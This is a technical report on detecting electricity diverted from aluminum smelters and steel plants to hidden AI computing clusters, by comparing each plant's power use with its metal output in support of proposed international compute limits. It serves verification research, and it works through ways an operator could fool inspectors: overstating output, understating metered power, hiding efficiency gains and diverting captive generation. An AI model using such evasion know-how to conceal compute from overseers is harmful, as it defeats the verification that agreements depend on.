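# Using aluminum and steel output to detect electricity diverted to hidden AI computing

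## What the check compares, and what it is meant to catch

Aluminum smelters and electric steel plants use very large amounts of electricity to make metal. Smelters produce aluminum in potlines, which are long rows of electrolytic cells wired in series. Electric steel plants melt scrap or reduced iron in electric arc furnaces. Each tonne of metal takes a roughly known amount of electricity. An outsider who knows how much electricity a plant used can therefore estimate how much metal it should have made and compare that estimate with the output the plant reports.

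This comparison, which we call output accounting, might be useful in AI governance. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the computing used to train AI models. A government that meant to break such an agreement would need electricity for its hidden chips. A metal plant could supply it, because the plant already has the power lines and its high electricity use would look normal. The question is whether a smelter's production would show that it was passing 100 megawatts of its supply to a hidden computing cluster.

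The check resembles nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors compare measured inputs, outputs and stocks of a material to detect diversion. Electricity is harder to account for because a plant uses it as it arrives and keeps no stock for inspectors to measure later. The metal is therefore the main physical trace of where the electricity went.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and chips

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a plant draws electricity, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount used by drawing one megawatt for one hour. Drawing a steady 100 MW for a year, or 8,760 hours, uses 876,000 MWh, or 0.876 terawatt-hours (TWh). Electricity intensity is the electricity used per tonne of metal made, in MWh/t. Diverted power is the average power, in megawatts, that is supplied to a plant for making metal but used by a hidden cluster.

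Published power figures suggest that 100 MW of diverted electricity could run roughly 55,000 to 64,000 H100s, the Nvidia AI chip usually used as a yardstick. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives 700 watts for a single H100, but the server around it also draws power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the server's datasheet to estimate about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW each, excluding the cooling of the building. To account for cooling and other overheads, the research group Epoch AI multiplies the power of the computing hardware by about 1.2 at sites run by the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 elsewhere (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). These overheads leave 71 to 83 MW of the 100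 MW for servers. Newer chips do more work per watt, so analysts count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance.

The power in this example is well below the capacity of the largest AI sites, but in the range of a frontier training run. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle could supply about 1,037 MW to its computing hardware, Colossus 2 about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene about 824 MW. Sites may not use all of this capacity, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. A large site can also run many jobs at once. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a chart built on Epoch AI's model database, puts the largest single training run at just over 100 MW as of August 2026.

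A diverted 100 MW is far more power than a violator would need under the strictest proposals. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations). According to their table, 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach that limit in under three hours, and 10,000 would reach it in a little over a day. At the same rate, the roughly 60,000 H100s that 100 MW could power would take about five hours.

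Two trends will reduce the size of the diversions worth catching. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three. If both trends held and their effects multiplied, the power needed to train a model of fixed ability in a fixed time would fall from 100 MW to about 21 MW in a year. Meanwhile, the largest sites are growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A check that could detect only clusters as large as the biggest sites would miss smaller ones able to repeat what those sites did a year or two before.

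### The reference smelter

To illustrate the arithmetic, this report uses an invented reference smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes of aluminum a year at 14 MWh/t. It uses 7 TWh a year, an average load of about 799 MW. Epoch AI gives a similar figure, 800 MW, for the average draw of the city of San Diego. Real smelters can be larger, and S&P Global reported an industry estimate of about 11 TWh for one smelter.

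If the plant gives up 100 MW for a year, it loses 0.876 TWh. At 14 MWh/t, that electricity would have made about 62,600 tonnes of aluminum, or 12.5% of output. The percentage is the diverted power divided by the plant's load, so a 10 MW cluster would reduce output by 1.25%, or about 6,300 tonnes. Annual figures also spread a short diversion over the whole year. A 100 MW cluster that ran for one month would leave a gap of only about 1% in the year's figures, but in that month it could pass the 10²⁴ threshold many times over.

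What an inspector would calculate is the unexplained electricity: the plant's electricity use minus what its output should have required.

unexplained electricity = electricity used − (normal intensity × metal made)

For the smelter above, that is 7,000,000 MWh minus 14 MWh per tonne times 437,400 tonnes, or the missing 876,000 MWh. The formula is the same for steel, although a steel plant's normal intensity is harder to determine. The smallest gap the check could detect depends on the errors in all three terms. A more basic difficulty is that the plant itself usually supplies the numbers.

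### Four sets of books

A plant that diverts 100 MW can present its accounts in four ways, and only one of them leaves a visible gap.

| Case | Electricity reported | Metal reported | Apparent intensity | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Both figures true | 7.00 TWh | 437,400 t | 16 MWh/t | The plant's past intensity; records of faults and restarts |
| B. Metal overstated | 7.00 TWh | 500,000 t | 14 MWh/t | Sales, shipments, stocks, raw materials |
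| C. Electricity understated | 6.12 TWh | 437,400 t | 14 MWh/t | A meter outside the plant's control |
| D. Efficiency concealed | 7.00 TWh | 500,000 t | 14 MWh/t | Independent measurement of the cells |

In case A nobody falsifies anything. The smelter reports all its electricity and all its metal, and its intensity appears to rise from 14 to 16 MWh/t. This could happen if different agencies collect the two figures and the operator does not expect anyone to divide one by the other. The reported figures reveal the increase but not its cause. The operator can offer innocent explanations, such as worn cells or a bad restart after an outage, so the inspector needs the plant's history and maintenance records to test them.

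In Case B, the operator hides the gap by overstating aluminum output. It reports 500,000 tonnes, so the smelter's intensity looks normal and the formula returns zero. But 62,600 of those tonnes were never made. Real aluminum leaves records of the raw materials bought to make it and of its sale, storage or passage through customs. The operator would have to falsify these records too, and some of them are held outside the plant.

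Checks on the metal don't help in case C. The smelter reports its reduced output truthfully and subtracts the cluster's share from its electricity, so its figures look like those of an ordinary smelter producing less than usual. An inspector could follow each tonne to its buyer and find nothing wrong. The smelter could even keep making 500,000 tonnes while drawing 899 MW and reporting 799 MW. Exposing this takes a reading that the operator cannot alter, from the utility or the company that runs the transmission line. Even that would miss many plants that rely on captive power, meaning generation that belongs to the plant or its parent company, because this electricity may never pass an outside utility's meter. An inspector would then have to estimate how much electricity the power station generates, for example from the fuel it burns.

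Case D is the most troubling of the four because the declared totals for electricity and output are both true. The smelter draws 7 TWh and makes 500,000 tonnes, but making the metal takes less electricity than it declares, and the rest goes to the cluster. To free a full 100 MW this way, it would have to run at about 12.25 MWh/t, and whether a working smelter can do that depends on the physics of the cells. But a plant that declares 14 MWh/t and achieves 13.5 still frees about 28.5 MW, enough for some 16,000 to 18,000 H100s. Only the declared intensity is false, so someone independent has to measure it at the potline.

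An operator could also combine the methods, freeing some power through unreported efficiency gains and covering the rest by modestly exaggerating output. So dividing electricity use by metal output can, by itself, catch only an honest or careless operator. It helps indirectly against others because they have to misstate a specific fact to produce a plausible ratio, and other evidence may help check that fact.

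### What proposals for AI agreements say about electricity

No AI agreement now in force requires these checks at metal plants. The agreements that researchers discuss are proposals, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their own draft does not yet exist.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found power monitoring in five, including Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), *Verification for International AI Governance*. They disagree with Scher and colleagues about how much it can do. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement rates power monitoring as very useful for checking another country's clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and gives it no credit below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a cluster of 10,000 draws about 10 MW and reply, in effect, that such a load is not distinctive. A utility can see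 a flat load of that size, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also draw power around the clock, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. Searching for unusually high consumption works at sites that should not need much power, but not at a smelter, which normally uses a lot.

Scher and Thiergart raise a different objection, that a violator could spread one training run over, say, twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would need only about 6 MW, or 0.75% of the reference smelter's load. They conclude that inspectors should focus on tracking chips from the factory onwards. That would be a better method if the records were complete, but Koopmanschap and Barten, working from Epoch AI's data, report that the owners of about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are known.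 They expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, far more than a hidden 100 MW cluster would need.

A violator could plausibly hide a data center in a factory. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warn that a data center might be disguised as another high-energy facility, such as a power plant. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) ranks ordinary industrial buildings as an easier hiding place than the sea floor or a mine, since the equipment arrives in normal shipments and the staff attract no attention. A smelter's power supply is also suitable. AlCircle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role* describes a closed smelter whose 482 MW grid connection attracted data center developers, who are openly converting it. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues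 (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that disguising a data center as another kind of facility probably costs more and takes more accomplices, any of whom might talk. At a smelter that still makes metal, the accomplices would probably have to include some potline operators, since they would notice the missing current.

Three existing ideas come close to output accounting. Wasil and colleagues mention economists who doubted China's reported growth because it did not fit the country's energy use, and suggest that the same principle could reveal unauthorized data centers. They do not apply it to individual plants and their products. Scher and Thiergart propose "power accounting", in which inspectors use the number and type of chips in a declared data center to calculate how much power it should draw, then look for an excess that would point to undeclared chips. This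 is the same logic as the smelter calculation, applied to a building already known to contain chips. Scher and colleagues discuss smelters directly. They note that satellites can see the transmission lines that feed smelters, and suggest that inspectors might visit all aluminum smelters to make sure that nobody has secretly turned one into a data center.

None of the three compares a plant's metal output with its electricity use, and neither do Koopmanschap and Barten in their analysis of power monitoring. Visits would show whether a plant is diverting electricity more directly than any calculation, if inspectors are allowed to enter every building on every site. Where they are not, or where there are too many plants to visit, comparing output with electricity use could at least suggest which plants to visit first.

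Baker and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that electricity is worth accounting for. Of the resources that AI development consumes, they favor counting computing power, because AI chips have few other uses. Electricity has many uses, and they note that it may be hard to trace a power plant's output to all of them. A smelter is a partial exception, since nearly all of its electricity is supposed to go into making a single product, which its operator weighs and sells.

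The newest studies analyze a site's metered power draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether a verifier can recognize training from fluctuations in that draw. Earlier researchers recognized training with 97% accuracy using a probe clamped around a chip's supply cables, but the signal is harder to find at a whole facility's meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much undeclared computing a given power record allows, without identifying the type of work. Both studies assume that the verifier already monitors the site. Inside a smelter, the nearest equivalent would be the independent meter that case C calls for, and the verifier would have to detect the training signal against the several hundred megawatts used for electrolysis.

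## How much aluminum a given amount of electricity makes

Smelters make aluminum by electrolysis, using an electric current to split alumina into aluminum and oxygen. Alumina, or aluminum oxide, is a white powder refined from bauxite ore. Each cell of a potline is a lined steel box of molten cryolite, a fluoride salt that dissolves alumina, with carbon anodes hanging into it. Current flows down from the anodes through the molten salt. Liquid aluminum collects at the bottom, while the oxygen combines with the anodes' carbon and leaves as carbon dioxide. Modern cells have 16 to 56 anodes and run at about 955 to 970 °C, according to *Optimisation of Power Modulation for Hall-Héroult Cells* (Wong, Larkin and colleagues, 2025), a study by engineers at the University of New South Wales and the smelting company Emirates Global Aluminium.

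The cells are in series, so the same current passes through all of them and their voltages add up. *Thermal-Mass Coupled Modeling and Optimal Scheduling of Aluminum Smelting Loads* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a potline of 280 cells at 500,000 amperes. Each cell takes just under 4 volts, so the line takes about 1,100 volts and draws 553 MW. The operator can turn the current up or down only for the whole line. To cut power to only some of the cells, the operator has to disconnect them and route the current around them.

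### Faraday's law

Faraday's law fixes how much metal a given electric charge can make. Each aluminum ion needs three electrons to become metal. A kilogram of aluminum contains about 37.06 moles of atoms, and a mole of electrons carries 96,485 coulombs, so the charge needed is

37.06 × 3 × 96,485 ≈ 10.73 million coulombs, or 2,980 ampere-hours.

Multiplying this charge by the cell voltage gives the energy. Real cells need somewhat more, because some of the metal reacts with the gas in the bath and turns back into oxide. The share of the current that ends up as metal is the current efficiency. This gives

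kWh per kg = 2.98 × cell voltage ÷ current efficiency.

A cell at 4.2 volts and 94% efficiency therefore uses 2.98 × 4.2 ÷ 0.94 = 13.3 kWh per kilogram of aluminum, or 13.3 MWh per tonne.

The factor of 2.98 is fixed, so operators can change only the voltage and the current efficiency. At the reference smelter, a tenth of a volt changes electricity use by about 0.32 MWh/t, or 18 MW across the plant. One percentage point of current efficiency changes it by about 0.14 MWh/t, or 8 MW. Small changes at each cell can therefore add up to the power used by a cluster of several thousand chips.

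Part of the voltage drives the chemical reaction and stays nearly constant when the current changes. The rest overcomes the electrical resistance of the bath, the anodes and the other conductors, and is proportional to the current. According to DoITPoMS, a university teaching site on materials science, the bath accounts for more than 80% of the resistance. The distance between the anodes and the metal pool is therefore the main control on voltage. Wong and colleagues' cell normally runs with a gap of 2.8 cm, which they allow to vary only between 2.5 and 5 cm. A narrower gap risks a short circuit, and a wider one could lift the anodes out of the bath.

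### From the cell to the site meter

The 13.3 MWh/t covers only the direct current used by the cells. The smelter also loses some electricity when its rectifiers convert alternating current from the grid, and it uses more for fans, pumps and pollution controls. *1.5 °C pathways for the Global Industry Classification (GICS) sectors* (2022) gives world averages of 13.4 MWh/t for the cells alone and 14.2 MWh/t with rectifiers and auxiliary equipment, a difference of about 6%. The reference smelter's 14 MWh/t is 13.3 at the cells plus 0.7 for everything else, so its electricity use per tonne is close to the world average.

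An inspector also has to know which parts of a smelter an electricity figure covers. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* counts electricity up to the point where workers tap liquid metal from the cells. It leaves out the casthouse, where the metal solidifies into ingots, and the plant that bakes the carbon anodes. Many smelters have both on site. If an inspector divided the gate meter's reading at one of these smelters by its metal output and compared the result with the Institute's figure, the electricity used by the casthouse and anode plant would seem unexplained.

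The Institute's figures are of limited help for judging a single plant because they are regional averages built from companies' voluntary reports, and the Institute generally does not publish data for individual companies. For China and the world, it also relies on estimates or on sources outside the industry. Producers in Iran, North Korea and several other countries have not reported their intensity, so an inspector would have to measure a baseline for a smelter there.

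### The range among working smelters

Chinese smelters made 59% of the world's aluminum in 2024, according to *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025* (Hasanbeigi and Springer, 2025), and most seem to use very similar amounts of electricity per tonne. S&P Global reported in February 2022 that the government had set an efficiency benchmark of 13,000 kWh/t and a minimum standard of 13,350 kWh/t, both measured as alternating current. About 10% of smelting capacity was more efficient than the benchmark and 20% was less efficient than the minimum standard, so roughly 70% fell within a range of 350 kWh/t, which is less than 3% of the electricity used per tonne. For a plant the size of the reference smelter, that range equals about 20 MW.

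The band is likely to fall. The Chinese government's *铝产业高质量发展实施方案（2025—2027年）*, its development plan for the aluminum industry, sets a target for more than 30% of capacity to reach the benchmark by 2027 and requires plants below the baseline to upgrade or close. But the average is changing slowly. SunSirs' *Domestic Electrolytic Aluminum Production Remained Stable in the First Half of 2025* reports that consumption per tonne fell by about 0.4% from a year earlier, partly because of better cathodes.

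Smelters outside China generally use more electricity per tonne. If Chinese plants average about 13.3 MWh/t and the world average is 14.2, the rest of the world must average roughly 15 to 15.5. This estimate is rough because the figures behind it come from different years and may not cover the same parts of the plant. Individual plants could use well above that. DoITPoMS describes an older type of cell, rated at 100 kA, that needs about 5 volts. At 94% efficiency, such a cell would use nearly 16 MWh/t before any auxiliary loads.

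The Norwegian company Hydro's pilot plant at Karmøy, which started in 2018, is at the efficient end of the range. In a 75-day test of 20 of its 60 full-size cells in late 2020, Hydro measured 12.27 MWh/t. Hydro had compared its target of 12.3 MWh/t with a world average of 14.1, but that average is close to the figure that includes rectifiers and auxiliaries, while the test measured cells. If 12.27 is a direct-current figure, adding the usual 6% for rectifiers and auxiliaries gives about 13 MWh/t for the site, which is no better than the Chinese benchmark.

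Hydro also planned 12 experimental cells at Karmøy that it expected to run at 11.5 to 11.8 kWh/kg. The reference smelter would need every cell to run at about 11.6 kWh/kg to free 100 MW through hidden efficiency gains alone, as in case D. An existing plant probably couldn't achieve that, but it could achieve a smaller hidden gain.

### Why one plant's intensity changes

The electricity a plant uses per tonne of aluminum depends mostly on the design of its cells, which changes only when the operator rebuilds them. Hasanbeigi and Springer also list the type of anode, the chemistry of the bath, the age of the plant and its load factor, meaning how fully it uses its capacity. Load factor matters because pollution controls and lighting use about the same power whether the potline is full or not, so a half-empty smelter uses more electricity per tonne.

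Other changes can happen within days. If too little alumina dissolves in the bath, the cell goes into an anode effect, in which the voltage jumps and the cell wastes power until the operator restores the feed. A cell that restarts after an outage needs electricity to heat up before it makes metal at its normal rate. Bath temperature also affects current efficiency, which Shen and colleagues allow to vary between 91% and 95% in their model. At 4.2 volts, a drop from 95% to 91% raises intensity from 13.2 to 13.8 MWh/t. For the reference smelter, the difference is about 33 MW, although a whole plant would rarely stay at either extreme for a year.

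Smelters also change their intensity on purpose when they modulate power, drawing less when electricity is scarce and more when it is cheap. Running below normal power often makes a smelter more efficient, at least in the cells themselves, because a lower current needs a lower voltage. This would help an operator who wanted to divert power while losing as little metal as possible.

### Closing cells or lowering the current

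Suppose the reference smelter runs a single line at 500 kA. At 4.2 volts per cell and 94% efficiency, it needs about 362 cells to make 500,000 tonnes a year. The operator could free power by disconnecting a tenth of the cells, or about 36. The remaining cells would run as before, so power and output would both fall by a tenth. The plant would free about 80 MW and lose 50,000 tonnes a year.

Alternatively, the operator could keep every cell running and cut the current by a tenth. By Faraday's law output again falls by a tenth, provided that current efficiency does not change. But power falls further. Assume that 1.7 of the 4.2 volts do not depend on the current. The other 2.5 volts do, so they fall by a tenth as well:

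- New voltage: 1.7 + (2.5 × 0.9) = 3.95 volts
- New power, as a share of the old: 0.9 × 3.95 ÷ 4.2 = 84.6%

The line now uses 15.4% less power, which frees about 123 MW for the same 50,000-tonne drop in output. Each tonne the smelter still makes takes 12.5 MWh of direct current instead of 13.3.

The power saved by lowering the current depends on how much of the voltage stays fixed. Shen and colleagues use a fixed 2.16 volts out of 3.95, a larger share than the assumed 1.7 out of 4.2, and with their numbers a 10% cut in current saves 14.1% of the power. If the disturbance also lowered current efficiency by one percentage point, output would fall by about 11% instead of 10%. In either case, lowering the current still frees more power per tonne of lost output than closing cells does.

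### The limit set by heat

An operator cannot simply keep the current low, because the current also keeps the cells hot. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* reports that about half the energy entering a cell leaves as heat, and puts the technical minimum for the process at 6.5 to 7 kWh/kg. Wong and colleagues similarly allow 6.6 kWh/kg for dissolving the alumina, splitting it and preheating the materials. In the example above, subtracting 6.6 kWh/kg leaves 6.7 kWh/kg of heat at full current. A 10% cut in current lowers the heat to 5.9 kWh/kg and the cell also makes less aluminum, so the total heat released in the cell drops by about 21%.

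The cell needs that heat to stay within a narrow temperature range. Molten cryolite would corrode through the side walls if a layer of it did not freeze against them. This frozen layer, called the ledge, has to be thick enough to protect the walls without filling the cell. Wong and colleagues set the limits at 2 and 15 cm. Shen and colleagues say the bath should be at 950 to 970 °C and only 5 to 15 °C above its freezing point. In their simulation, the bath reached the lower temperature limit about 6 hours after a 5% cut in power. They have not yet checked the model against measurements from a working smelter, but Wong and colleagues' simulations gave similar timescales, with the bath temperature taking more than 6 hours to settle after a change and the ledge taking more than 12.

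If the bath cools too far, it begins to freeze, while the aluminum under it stays liquid down to 660 °C. Wong and colleagues mention earlier attempts at modulation in which cryolite froze on the bottom of the cells, disturbed the flow of metal and made the cells unstable. If the power stays off, the metal solidifies too. Shen and colleagues warn that one frozen cell can shut down a whole potline, and that restarting it costs tens of millions of dollars. This risk helps explain why smelters are cautious about varying their power. In field tests, the American producer Alcoa found that smelters could vary their power by about 2% to 4% to help balance the grid, although Shen and colleagues cite industrial studies in which current changes of 10% to 30% were physically feasible. The 100 MW diversion is 12.5% of the reference smelter's load.

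Short diversions are easier because a hot cell stores heat. Wong and colleagues simulated a smelter that used 20% less power by day and 20% more by night, and found combinations of current and anode gap that kept the cells within their limits. A 100 MW cluster would need five hours to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold. It would use 500 MWh in that time, enough to make about 36 tonnes of aluminum at a plant that makes 1,370 tonnes a day. A smelter that already modulates its power could probably supply one such run without risking its cells. But 60,000 chips are expensive, and a developer would presumably want to run them all the time.

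If a diversion lasts for months, the cells need a new, stable heat balance. The operator could raise the anodes to widen the gap, which adds resistance and therefore heat, but this uses up much of the power saved by lowering the current. To restore all the lost heat after a 10% cut in current, the voltage would have to rise to about 4.44 volts. Power would then be only 5% below normal, while output would still be down 10%. In effect, the plant saves only the 6.6 MWh that each missing tonne would have needed for the reaction and preheating, while the rest of that tonne's usual electricity still goes into keeping the cells warm.

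The operator would do better to reduce the heat that escapes. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* describes a technology first developed to draw heat out of the side walls and later adapted to hold heat in when the current is low. Trimet, a German producer, has fitted heat exchangers to 120 of the 360 cells at its Essen smelter and has run them flexibly since May 2019, according to NRW.Energy4Climate's *Flexible electrolysis process for aluminium by TRIMET*. AlCircle reports that the design allows power to rise or fall by 25%, but for several hours at most. Shen and colleagues add that retrofitting costs have kept such equipment from spreading widely. An operator planning a long diversion might well pay for it, but inspectors could ask why a smelter that never modulates its power had bought it.

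Closing cells avoids the problem because the remaining cells keep their normal current and heat. But the smelter loses more metal per megawatt, and restarting the closed cells is expensive.

### Output lost per diverted megawatt

The table shows how much less aluminum the reference smelter would make if 100 MW were diverted for a year, assuming that the whole site's load changes in proportion to the potline's. The last column shows the diversion that an inspector would infer from the missing metal, using the normal 14 MWh/t.

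| How the operator frees 100 MW | Output lost in a year | Tonnes lost per MW | Diversion inferred at 14 MWh/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the current by 8.1%, leave the anode gap alone | 40,500 t | 405 | 65 MW |
| Close 12.5% of the cells | 62,600 t | 626 | 100 MW |
| Lower the current by 25%, widen the gap to restore all the heat | 126,000 t | 1,260 | 202 MW |

The average intensity gives the right answer only when the operator closes cells. If the operator instead lowers the current and can keep the cells from freezing, each missing tonne frees about 21.7 MWh rather than 14, so the earlier estimate of 62,600 tonnes overstates the lost output by more than half. An inspector who divided the smelter's electricity by its metal output would get an apparent intensity of 15.2 MWh/t instead of 16 and miss about a third of the diverted power. If the operator widens the gap, the estimate understates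 the lost output. Wong and colleagues expect smelters in practice to fall between these extremes, partly compensating for the lost heat and partly relying on stored heat. For a steady diversion, an operator who invested in reducing heat loss could get close to the result in the first row, so 405 tonnes per megawatt is the safer figure for judging whether an inspector would notice.

An inspector who knew the number of working cells and the current through them could do better, because Faraday's law would give a ceiling on output without any assumption about intensity. Suppose the operator frees 100 MW by lowering the current to about 460 kA and still declares 500,000 tonnes. The 362 cells would need a current efficiency of 102% to make that much metal, which is impossible. If the operator closed 45 cells instead, the remaining 317 would need 107%. But freeing 10 MW would require lowering the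 current by only 0.8%, and the declared output would then imply an efficiency of 94.7%, which is within the normal range.

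## Why steel output is a weaker guide to electricity use

In an aluminum smelter, electric current produces the metal directly, so a given current can make only a limited amount. Most steelmaking has no such limit, because electricity mainly supplies heat, which fuel can also supply, or runs equipment such as pumps and rolling mills. The electricity used per tonne of steel depends mostly on whether the plant melts scrap in an arc furnace, reduces iron ore with coal in a blast furnace, or reduces the ore with hydrogen.

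### Electric arc furnaces

Arc furnaces melt scrap with an electric arc between graphite electrodes and the metal. *Beyond Tomorrow* (2026), a paper on electrifying heavy industry, reports that scrap supplies about 30% of the nearly 2 billion tonnes of steel the world makes each year.

*Theoretical Minimum Energies To Produce Steel for Selected Conditions* (Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues, 2000) reports that melting pure iron and heating it to 1,600 °C takes at least 369 kWh/t. It puts the actual energy use of arc furnaces at 2.1 to 2.4 GJ/t (roughly 580 to 670 kWh/t), including fuel as well as electricity. According to worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry*, electricity supplies 50–70% of the energy used on the scrap route, and gas and coal supply the rest.

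Published figures for the electricity alone that arc furnaces use differ by a factor of two. Primetals' brochure *EAF Quantum* advertises consumption as low as 280 kWh/t. This can be below the theoretical minimum because burning fuel and preheating the charge can supply part of the heat. *A Process-Aware Demand Response Evaluation Framework for Hydrogen-Integrated Zero-Carbon Steel Plants* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured 590 kWh/t at a commercial plant melting cold reduced iron, which is ore that has lost its oxygen to a hot gas without melting.

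The metal charged into the furnace explains much of the difference. Ji and colleagues fitted a heat-balance model to the plant, and the model's coefficients imply about 447 kWh/t for scrap, 566 for cold reduced iron and 331 for reduced iron that enters the furnace still hot. The table shows how much some common changes would affect electricity use at a furnace making 1 million tonnes a year. The figures for dirt, air, cold reduced iron and liquid pig iron come from Fruehan and colleagues' theoretical calculations, and those for oxygen and gas come from statistical fits to data from working furnaces.

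| Change | Effect on electricity use | Average power at 1 million t/year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% dirt in the scrap | +18 kWh/t | +2 MW |
| 100 m³ of air drawn in per tonne | +46 to 63 kWh/t | +5 to 7 MW |
| Cold reduced iron for half the scrap | +11 to 75 kWh/t | +1 to 9 MW |
| Liquid pig iron for half the scrap | −223 kWh/t | −25 MW |
| Hot reduced iron instead of cold | −235 kWh/t | −27 MW |
| 10 m³ more oxygen per tonne | −43 kWh/t | −5 MW |
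| 5 m³ more natural gas per tonne | −40 kWh/t | −5 MW |

Dirt raises electricity use because the furnace has to melt it into slag. Air raises it too, because its nitrogen carries heat away. Cold reduced iron contains some rock and leftover iron oxide, which also take energy to process. Pig iron, the carbon-rich product of a blast furnace, can arrive molten, which reduces the electricity needed for melting. Oxygen saves electricity by burning carbon and other elements in the molten metal, although a plant that makes its own oxygen uses some electricity to do so.

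A steel furnace draws little power compared with an aluminum smelter. At an assumed 450 kWh/t, a furnace making 1 million tonnes a year averages only 51 MW, so adding a 100 MW cluster would nearly triple the site's load. Closing the furnace would free only half the power the cluster needs. The operator would have to draw extra electricity and either keep it out of the accounts, as in case C, or explain an apparent intensity of 1,326 kWh/t. To bring the apparent intensity back to 450 kWh/t, it would have to declare 2.95 million tonnes of steel instead of 1 million.

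The plant's grid connection might still be big enough, because it has to carry the furnace's peak load. CMP notes in a guide for electric utilities that transformer loads can reach 150 MVA, which is at most 150 MW.

A 10 MW cluster would be much harder to notice. It would raise the plant's apparent intensity from 450 to 538 kWh/t, and the operator could attribute the increase to more reduced iron or dirtier scrap. The operator could also free the power without changing the plant's declared intensity. Using 10 m³ more oxygen and 5 m³ more natural gas per tonne would save about 9.5 MW if the oxygen were made off site. An inspector would then have to infer the electricity savings from the gas and oxygen bills.

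The check is much more accurate if the inspector knows what went into the furnace. For the cold-iron charge, Ji and colleagues' model predicted 566 kWh/t against the measured 590, an error of 4.1%. At 1 million tonnes a year, that error averages less than 3 MW. This is only one comparison, at a plant whose iron the researchers had analyzed chemically, and scrap is more variable. But it suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of charge records, which inspectors could request.

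They would also need to know what else the meter covers. Fruehan and colleagues put the actual energy used in cold rolling at 1.0 to 1.4 GJ/t. If half of that were electricity, a plant that cold-rolled all its steel would use another 16 to 22 MW per million tonnes of annual output.

A meter that records power every few seconds or minutes could help distinguish an arc furnace from a computing cluster, because the furnace's load fluctuates during melting and usually drops between batches, while the cluster's is much steadier. The contrast is weaker at newer plants. *Beyond Tomorrow* notes that direct-current furnaces cause less flicker than older alternating-current ones, and Primetals' design keeps the power on during charging and tapping.

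### Blast furnaces and their waste gas

Blast furnaces get most of their energy from coal. *The Value of Recycling for Low-Carbon Energy Systems* (2022), a study of Germany's energy transition, assumes 5,057 kWh of coal and coke per tonne of pig iron and only 62 kWh of electricity. The oxygen converter, which burns excess carbon out of the iron to make steel, adds 18 kWh/t. An integrated works has the blast furnace and converter on one site, often with coke ovens and rolling mills, so it uses more electricity than these two figures suggest. But it can generate much of this electricity itself.

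The generators burn waste gas. Burning coke produces carbon monoxide, which removes oxygen from the ore, but some of it leaves the furnace unused and can still burn. Coke ovens and converters also give off combustible gas. Fruehan and colleagues estimate that these gases can contain as much as 6 to 10 GJ of energy per tonne of steel. The works burns some of the gas to preheat the furnace's air supply and to reheat steel for rolling, and can use the rest to make steam to generate electricity.

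Suppose, for illustration, that a steelworks makes 5 million tonnes of steel a year and has 3 GJ of gas per tonne left over for a power station that is 35% efficient. The station would generate about 292 kWh per tonne of steel, or 166 MW on average. If the operator diverted 100 MW of that to a hidden cluster, the blast furnace would make as much iron as before, and the steelworks would buy more electricity from the grid or sell less to it.

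An inspector can therefore infer little from steel output about how much grid electricity a steelworks buys. Two steelworks with the same output might buy very different amounts, depending on how much gas each recovers and where it burns that gas. The 100 MW in the example corresponds to 1.8 GJ of gas per tonne of steel, which is less than the spread in Fruehan and colleagues' estimate.

The operator could even avoid buying more electricity. Reheating cold steel slabs for rolling takes at least 825 MJ/t, according to Fruehan and colleagues. If the works reheated slabs with purchased natural gas instead of waste gas, and sent the saved waste gas to the power station, it would gain about 46 MW. Its steel output and grid purchases would stay the same, and only its natural gas bill would rise.

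To find the missing power, an auditor would have to balance coal, gas and electricity together:

electricity used by the works = grid purchases + own generation − electricity sold − diverted power

The steelworks' own generation depends on how much gas its power station burns, the energy in that gas and the station's efficiency. The auditor could check the amount of gas by starting with the energy in the coal and subtracting what went into the iron, the stoves and the reheating furnaces, and what the works flared. Small errors matter because the coal holds so much energy. If the auditor overestimated the energy in the coal by 2% and the whole error carried through to the estimate of the power station's gas, the estimate of generation would be about 20 MW too high.

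Metering this captive power at the station would be simpler, but inspectors would also need to meter the steelworks' own loads to know where the electricity went.

### Hydrogen

Hydrogen-based steelmaking is closer to aluminum smelting because electricity drives the chemistry, although indirectly. Electrolyzers split water to make hydrogen, which takes the oxygen out of the ore and leaves as steam. An arc furnace then melts the iron. The reaction is

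Fe₂O₃ + 3H₂ → 2Fe + 3H₂O

and it needs about 54 kg of hydrogen per tonne of iron. If the electrolyzers use an assumed 50 kWh/kg, making the hydrogen takes 2.7 MWh. Melting the cold iron adds about 0.6 MWh, and heating and compressing the hydrogen takes more, so 3.5 MWh/t is a reasonable working assumption for the whole plant.

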